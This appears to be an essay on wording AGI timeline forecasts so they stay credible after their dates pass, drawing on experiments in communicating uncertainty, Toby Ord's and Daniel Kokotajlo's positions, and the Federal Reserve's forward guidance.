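For AI timelines, the experiment applies more to sceptics than to people who issue warnings. Someone who calls AGI by 2027 "unlikely" will look worse if it arrives than someone who gave it a 20% chance. AI safety advocates fear a year in which nothing happens, and in that case numbers seem to lose their advantage over words or even do worse. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, repeated the comparison in two experiments. Numbers again did better when an event with a low stated probability occurred, but words did better when such an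 event did not occur. When the stated probability was high, the format made no difference.

If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance might therefore get slightly less credit than one who called it unlikely. Forecasters who said "80%" and "likely" would probably lose credibility equally. But Collins and Mandel also found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than numbers do. Many listeners would take "unlikely" to mean that they needn't do anything, which is the wrong message if a 20% chance of AGI is enough to justify preparing.

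Experiments with many forecasts in a row are more encouraging about stating probabilities. Burgeno and Joslyn describe one (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) in which participants used temperature forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. Those who also saw the probability of freezing trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only a temperature, and forecast errors damaged their trust and their decisions less. LeClerc and Joslyn's later false-alarm experiment, described earlier, used the same kind of task and also found a benefit. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest this is because a forecast that admitted doubt seems less wrong afterwards and may seem more honest to begin with.

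Their own 2023 experiment shows roughly how much protection a probability gives. Without one, each inch of error multiplied the odds of a lower trust rating by 1.17. With one, it multiplied them by 1.13. For an error of five inches this compounds to

1.17⁵ ≈ 2.2 without a probability, and 1.13⁵ ≈ 1.8 with one.

The probability softened the blow, but most of it remained.

Confident forecasters risk losing more trust if they turn out to be wrong. Gaertig and Simmons cite experiments by Sah, Tenney and their colleagues in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily check who had been right. Once people could see the results, confidence helped accurate advisers, but those who had been confident and wrong got low credibility ratings. When checking was impossible or expensive, people believed confident advisers whether or not they were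 accurate, and the more confident an adviser sounded, the less interested people were in paying to see the adviser's record.

Someone who announces in 2026 that AGI will certainly arrive in 2029 can benefit from sounding certain until then, because the evidence that would expose a mistake doesn't exist yet and the confident tone discourages people from looking up earlier predictions. Sounding certain therefore suits a forecaster who cares mostly about attention before the date, but it is a risk for one who expects to be giving advice afterward.

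### Does a hedge pay for itself?

A numerical hedge seems to reduce trust very little when people first hear it, and it may even make them more likely to follow the advice. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, likewise found that it made no difference before the outcome whether an expert had used words, numbers or both. A numerical hedge can therefore be worthwhile even if it brings little benefit later. A vague hedge is harder to justify, because saying only that a figure could be higher or lower reduces trust immediately, and these experiments give no evidence that it restores that trust later.

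Giving probabilities is less certain to help trust after a forecast misses. In the weather experiments, the benefit seems to depend on the probabilities being reliable. Some students in Burgeno and Joslyn's first experiment in 2020 saw probabilities between 30% and 60%, but heavy snow followed half the time whatever the stated figure, and the probabilities did not improve trust. They did help in the 2023 experiment, where they were reliable. The two experiments differed in other ways, but it makes sense that probabilities stop helping once people learn they are uninformative.

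Students who make 130 decisions can check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Nobody can check a forecaster's probability of AGI this way, and few members of the public will ever look up the forecaster's record on smaller questions.

Almost none of the experiments concerned events that are both years away and catastrophic. Climate research comes closest. Gaertig and Simmons cite a 2016 study by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people trusted scientists' projections of temperature and sea level more when the projections came with a 90% confidence interval. The trend-effect studies also used forecasts for 2100. But people in those studies could not find out whether the projections came true. The volcano experiment did include an outcome, but only in an invented story that people read in a few minutes.

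It is also unclear whether people see the arrival of AGI as a matter of chance, like a football score, or as something a good enough expert could work out. In a conference presentation, Rude (2023) asks whether this perception could explain why precise forecasts seem more credible in some studies and ranges in others. If people think the date is knowable, they may take a wide range as a sign that the forecaster hasn't done the work.

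The short gap between forecast and outcome in these experiments probably makes hedges look more effective than they would be for AI timelines. A participant who reads "20% likelihood" and learns the result a few screens later still remembers the 20%. But someone who hears an AI timeline in 2026 may remember only the year by 2029, especially if the headline left out the probability. A hedge can't soften a miss for someone who has forgotten it or never heard it.

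## How can a timeline be worded so that it holds up after its date?

Forecasters can't control which part of a timeline people will remember, but they can word it so that part still makes sense on its own. The wording should also help people who have to make decisions before the date. These aims can conflict because a vague warning, though hard to prove wrong, is also hard to act on.

### One forecast in six wordings

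At the start of 2025, the invented forecaster from the first section considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive. The forecaster gave it a 28% chance of arriving by the end of that year, 54% by the end of 2029 and 62% by the end of 2030, which left 38% for later or never.

To state a range, the forecaster also has to decide how to spread that 38%. Suppose that after 2030 AGI has an 8% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. The chance that it still hasn't arrived *n* years after 2030 is

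0.38 × 0.92ⁿ,

which falls to 10% after 16 years, at the end of 2046. The chance of arrival by the end of 2026 was also 10%, so the forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2046. The far end of that range is its weakest part. An annual chance of 5% would move it to 2056, and someone who gives more than a 10% chance that AGI will never arrive can't name a far end at all.

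The table gives six wordings of this forecast. The headlines and criticisms are guesses based on how people have reported and attacked past AI forecasts. Every version would also need a definition of AGI.

| Wording | Likely headline | What a critic could say in January 2028 if nothing had happened | What a reader could do with it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The most likely year for AGI is 2027." | "AGI in 2027" | "It didn't come." | Prepare for 2027, and perhaps give up afterwards |
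| "My median is 2029, with an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2046." | "AGI by 2029" | "A 20-year range is hardly a forecast." | Plan for 2029, then check the plan against early and late arrival |
| "There is a 28% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and a 54% chance by the end of 2029." | "One in four chance of AGI by 2027" | "You alarmed people about something you thought unlikely." | Decide whether a precaution is worth its cost |
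| "I can't rule out AGI before 2028, and it will probably arrive before 2036." | "AGI could come before 2028" | "You hinted at 2027 and left yourself a way out." | See that both early and late arrival matter, but not how much |
| "Once AI can reliably complete month-long software projects, I expect AGI within three years." | "AGI within three years" | "You never committed to a date." | Watch for the milestone and prepare a response to it |
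| "Nobody knows how to control advanced AI, so work on safety should start now." | "Expert warns of AI danger" | "You always say that." | Support safety rules, but not choose between quick and slow projects |

The single year probably spreads best, since climate forecasts that stated no uncertainty had a larger online presence than those that did. But this forecaster thought there was a 72% chance that 2027 would end without AGI, so the version people are most likely to repeat is also likely to look wrong. Experiments suggest that confident advisers lose more credibility once people can see their mistakes. Adding "most likely" helps little, because many readers will take it to mean that AGI will probably arrive that year.

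A median with a range has better experimental support. Numerical ranges barely reduced trust in the source, and people followed advice slightly more often when it came with an interval. A range can also show disagreements that medians don't. In Lifland and colleagues' August forecasts for an automated coder, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were about two years apart, but Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland's forecast did not reach 90% until October 2070.

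Probabilities for fixed years are the most useful wording for someone making a decision. Suppose a ministry could spend £20 million on emergency plans that would prevent £100 million of damage if AGI arrived by the end of 2027. The plans are worth the money if the chance of AGI by then is above 20%, so a forecast of 28% would justify them. None of the other five wordings gives the ministry that probability. Officials would make the same kind of calculation if they used volcano forecasts in the way Ardid and colleagues propose.

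This wording also stays useful if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027. Of the remaining 72%, 26 points were for 2028 and 2029, so readers can work out that the old forecast now implies a 36% chance of AGI in those two years. A reader who started at even odds between this forecaster and a sceptic who had put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 5% should still give the forecaster a 43% chance of being right. The public may be less generous, since people seem to give slightly less credit to forecasts in numbers than to forecasts in words when an unlikely event doesn't happen.

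### Ord's case for broad timelines

The fourth wording follows a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people still disagree about when AI will transform the world, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of them are mistaken.

Ord forecasts "transformative AI", loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, he said he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

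Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 to show how much a single number leaves out. The most likely year for AGI was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. The median was 2030, four years away, and the 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord imagines explaining this to a policymaker, who concludes that the forecaster has no idea and that AGI could come next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord thinks this conclusion undersells the forecast but is much better than "4 years", which almost everyone would hear as three to five.

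Ord thinks that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", though academics may hope they will understand it as a median. He expects complaints in 2027 because so many people heard of the scenario and so many journalists reported it as a precise prediction. He advises people who work on AI risk to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI takes a long time.

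Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. These are also probabilities by fixed dates, and officials might find them easier to use because they already plan around elections.

A reader then asked how to explain timelines to friends who don't think in distributions. The reader had tried saying that it "could well be between 2030 and 2040", but most people found this "pathetically vague". Ord said he didn't know the best answer, but suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out it happening before 2030" but think it "will probably happen before 2040". The reader thought this might work for policymakers, though less well for friends.

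Ord's sentence is short and covers both early and late arrival, but it may not be true. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had a median of 2050 for AGI, even assuming it arrives this century, so they did not think AGI was likely before 2040. Ord's own median of 2038 only just justifies "probably". The sentence would be safer if it described one named person's forecast.

"Can't rule out" is also a poor guide to action, because it could mean a 2% chance or a 28% chance. An official who would rather do nothing can focus on the later date. Ord anticipates this and compares such an official to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, then carries on as if it won't because experts also consider no eruption credible. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* also counts it as a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.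 But a wording without probabilities makes this mistake easier.

Nobody appears to have tested Ord's sentence, but the closest experiments give some reason for doubt. Vague verbal hedges reduced trust more than numerical ranges did, and people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably". The invented forecaster could avoid most of these problems by giving the chances as about one in four before 2028 and three in four before 2036.

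Another participant suggested giving the three years by which the forecaster sees a 25%, 50% and 75% chance. American universities publish the middle half of their students' entrance-test scores in a similar way, and applicants and their parents seem to understand it. The first reader replied that three numbers would confuse over 90% of people even more than two. Neither had any data, and a short survey could settle this.

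### Kokotajlo's case for being specific

Kokotajlo and colleagues also dislike vague claims about the future, but they responded by making theirs as concrete and quantitative as possible. They accepted that this meant describing only one of many possible futures, and planned to give prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They found that writing a complete story made them notice questions and connections they had missed.

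The predictions were specific enough that Lifland and Kokotajlo could later forecast in a new way, by grading them and using the results to work out new dates for the rest of the story. They couldn't have done this with a warning that AI might soon become powerful.

Being specific also lets a forecaster build a record. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checks 35 predictions from Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. The evaluator judged 19 of them completely correct (7 of 9 for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024). This is impressive for a story written before ChatGPT, although one person did the grading and Kokotajlo had offered the story as only one way things might go. His accuracy also fell as the dates got further away, so a good record over a year or two is weaker evidence about a date ten years off.

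Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, recommends making predictions that can be proved wrong and stating a level of confidence in them. Someone who is wrong can then see whether they were confidently wrong or just guessing. A scenario told as a single series of events makes this harder. Readers may give every detail the same confidence, although the whole sequence is much less likely than any one event in it.

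A more serious difficulty is that the easiest milestones to check may not be the ones that matter. One reader told Ord that people would argue for years about whether AI "could take over from humanity", and asked for something measurable. Ord replied that he wants to know the deadline for solving the problem of controlling AI. If he forecast when AI could do 99% of today's fully remote jobs, he would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline. The answer might also depend on the last 1% of jobs, some of which might stay with people for legal or personal reasons.

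Ord's looser definition also has a drawback. He gave three examples of what would count as transformative: AI that could take over, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. In a LessWrong discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one participant argued that these could happen years apart and would need three separate forecasts. A forecaster can handle this by giving a date for a milestone that people can check and separately estimating how long the danger would take to follow.

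Ord and Kokotajlo disagree less than their slogans suggest. Kokotajlo publishes the broad distributions that Ord recommends, and Ord praises him for being open about them. Giving probabilities for fixed years satisfies both Kokotajlo, who wants forecasts to be specific, and Ord, who wants them to be broad. They mainly differ over what the public should see first. Kokotajlo led with a vivid story set in one year, while Ord would lead with the uncertainty.

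### What the Federal Reserve learned from naming a date

Central banks have also had to choose between naming a date and naming conditions. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero. It wanted people to expect low rates for a long time, because that expectation makes long-term borrowing cheaper straight away. *The Effects of Policy Guidance on Perceptions of the Fed's Reaction Function* (Femia, Friedman and Sack, 2013) describes how the Fed's wording about future rates changed.

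| Date | How long the Fed expected to keep rates near zero |
|---|---|
| December 2008 | "for some time" |
| March 2009 | "for an extended period" |
| August 2011 | "at least through mid-2013" |
| January 2012 | "at least through late 2014" |
| September 2012 | "at least through mid-2015" |
| December 2012 | At least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, projected inflation was no higher than 2.5% and long-term inflation expectations were stable |

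Specialists responded strongly to the first date. The New York Fed surveys primary dealers, the financial firms that trade directly with it. Just before the August 2011 announcement, they put the chance that rates would first rise in the second half of 2013 or later at 18% on average. In the next survey, the average was 78%.

Moving the date was riskier, because a later date could mean either that the economy looked worse, which would discourage businesses, or that the Fed had become more willing to keep rates low as the economy recovered, which would encourage them. Narayana Kocherlakota, who ran the Minneapolis Fed, said in the bank's *Better Policy Through Better Communication* that another change of date would be confusing.

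The dealers seem to have worked out the conditions for themselves. After each extension, they expected the Fed to wait for lower unemployment before raising rates, so they evidently didn't take the extensions only as bad news about the economy. By the time the Fed announced its thresholds, the dealers' answers already implied an unemployment threshold of around 6.5% if inflation was 2%. Femia and colleagues conclude that the new wording did not change what dealers expected the Fed to do, though it may have made them more certain. This is good evidence that specialists can understand a date, but it doesn't show that they understand conditions better.

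Conditions let people adjust the timing themselves when the news changes. The Fed first said that its threshold of 6.5% unemployment matched its mid-2015 date. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Which Fed Guidance Should We Believe?*, unemployment then fell much faster than the Fed had expected, so the two kinds of guidance pointed to different times. The threshold was the earliest point at which the Fed would consider raising rates, but the San Francisco Fed warned that markets might misread it as a trigger for an immediate rise or as a long-run goal. The Fed did not raise rates until December 2015, well after unemployment had fallen below 6.5%.

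Households seem to pay little attention to distant guidance of this sort. *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations* reports an experiment in which more than 25,000 Americans received different information about inflation and interest rates. Information about rates this year and next strongly affected their expectations, but information about later years had no additional effect. Michael Weber compared German households with similar ones abroad and found that Germans bought more durable goods before a rise in sales tax but did not react to the European Central Bank's guidance on interest rates.

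People forecasting AI progress can use some of this approach. When Kokotajlo moved his dates, readers had to work out whether AI progress had slowed or he had changed his model. If a forecast is worded as three years after a stated milestone, readers can adjust the date themselves if the milestone comes early. This wording will probably help specialists and officials more than the public.

The comparison is limited because the Fed sets interest rates, while nobody sets when AGI arrives. The Fed's wording was partly a promise, but a forecast that AGI will arrive within three years of AI completing month-long projects is still uncertain, and the forecaster can still miss the date. Conditions therefore suit government commitments better than forecasts. A government can promise to require outside testing once AI reaches a certain capability, and it can keep that promise whether this happens in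 2027 or 2035.

### What to publish alongside the date

Even a well-worded timeline can fail if forecasters don't say how sure they are or explain why a date moved. Experiments support some of the remedies, though mostly indirectly, and others are reasoned but untested advice.

| Practice | Support |
|---|---|
| Publishing the chance that the date will pass | Indirect evidence: probabilities softened the effect of errors in weather experiments |
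| Naming in advance what would change the forecast | Reasoned advice |
| Revising on a schedule, in both directions | Indirect evidence: changing a forecast cost less trust than getting it wrong, but nobody tested a schedule |
| Showing old and new figures on the same measure | Indirect evidence from experiments on trends, and one clear case of misreporting |
| Grading forecasts in public | Mostly reasoned advice; accurate advisers gained credibility when people could see results |
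| Betting | Reasoned advice |
| Choosing a title without a year | Reasoned advice drawn from one case |

The easiest detail to add to a timeline is the chance that the date will pass. In early 2026 Kokotajlo could have said, "2028 is my most likely year, and there is a 73% chance that the year will end without such an AI." That is much clearer than a note explaining that 2028 is a mode. The chance should probably go in the same sentence as the year, since a journalist may not read the next sentence.

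If forecasters say publicly in advance what would change their forecasts, critics can't easily accuse them of inventing excuses later. Ryan Greenblatt did this well in a post for Redwood Research. He said that if AI reached the June 2026 checkpoint described earlier, he would move his median for the full automation of AI research to around mid-2029. If progress matched his own slower expectations, he would move his forecasts slightly later. Expecting a small move later didn't make him biased, because he also saw some chance of a large move earlier.

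Such a rule works only if people can tell whether its condition has been met. In this case they couldn't, because estimates of the speed-up varied too widely. Forecasters should name both the number they are waiting for and the survey or test they will use to measure it.

When forecasters publish revisions regularly, a change looks routine rather than like an admission of error. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter. They were busy with other publications, so the next update came in mid-August, labeled "Q2.5". They opened it by saying that their timelines hadn't changed much, which would hardly have justified a special announcement. METR's study then prompted Lifland and colleagues to publish an extra update in November. The study was important enough to justify one, but forecasters who publish only after dramatic news will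 seem to change their minds more suddenly than they do.

A full history helps readers judge each revision and may stop them from expecting a trend to continue. It must keep the same milestone, statistic and conditions throughout, or readers may make the same mistake as the newspapers. Old pages also need updating, because people still quote them. At the top of its January clarification, the AI Futures Project added a note directing readers to the April forecasts.

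Public grading is most useful to readers when the forecaster publishes the grading rules before the results come in and someone else applies them. Sceptics should register their predictions too, because grading only bold forecasts would repeat the bias that lets cautious forecasters escape blame.

Bets make people commit to exact terms, but they work badly for AGI. A commenter on a forum post about the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. The commenter acknowledged that this doesn't work for people who are certain that doom or utopia will soon follow AGI, since winning money would then do them little good.

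One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose the sceptic gives the invented forecaster $100 now, and the forecaster repays a larger sum only if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027. Leaving aside interest, the forecaster, who sees a 72% chance of having to repay, expects to gain if the repayment is below about $139. The sceptic, who gives AGI a 5% chance, expects to gain if it is above about $105. Any sum between the two suits both. But a bank might lend the forecaster money on better terms, as the reader admitted, and a small bet shows little about what someone believes.

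The title probably matters most, because many people will read nothing else. In the discussion of Ord's essay, one of the scenario's authors defended the choice of 2027. He thought it was fine to set a story in its most likely year, as long as that year fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers were open about it. Another participant explained why a detailed story tends to run early. Someone may expect a project to take six months but can list only four months of steps, because the other two are for delays they can't predict individually.

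That is a good reason to set a story in 2027, but not to put the year in the title, where there is no room for the explanation. A title could instead name the event or the decision at stake. A range such as "AI 2027–2047" would be accurate but clumsy, and nobody has tested how much attention either kind of title would lose. The year in the title of the team's newest scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, refers to a proposed delay, not a forecast, but someone who sees only the title could easily think that the team has moved its *AI 2027* prediction 13 years later.
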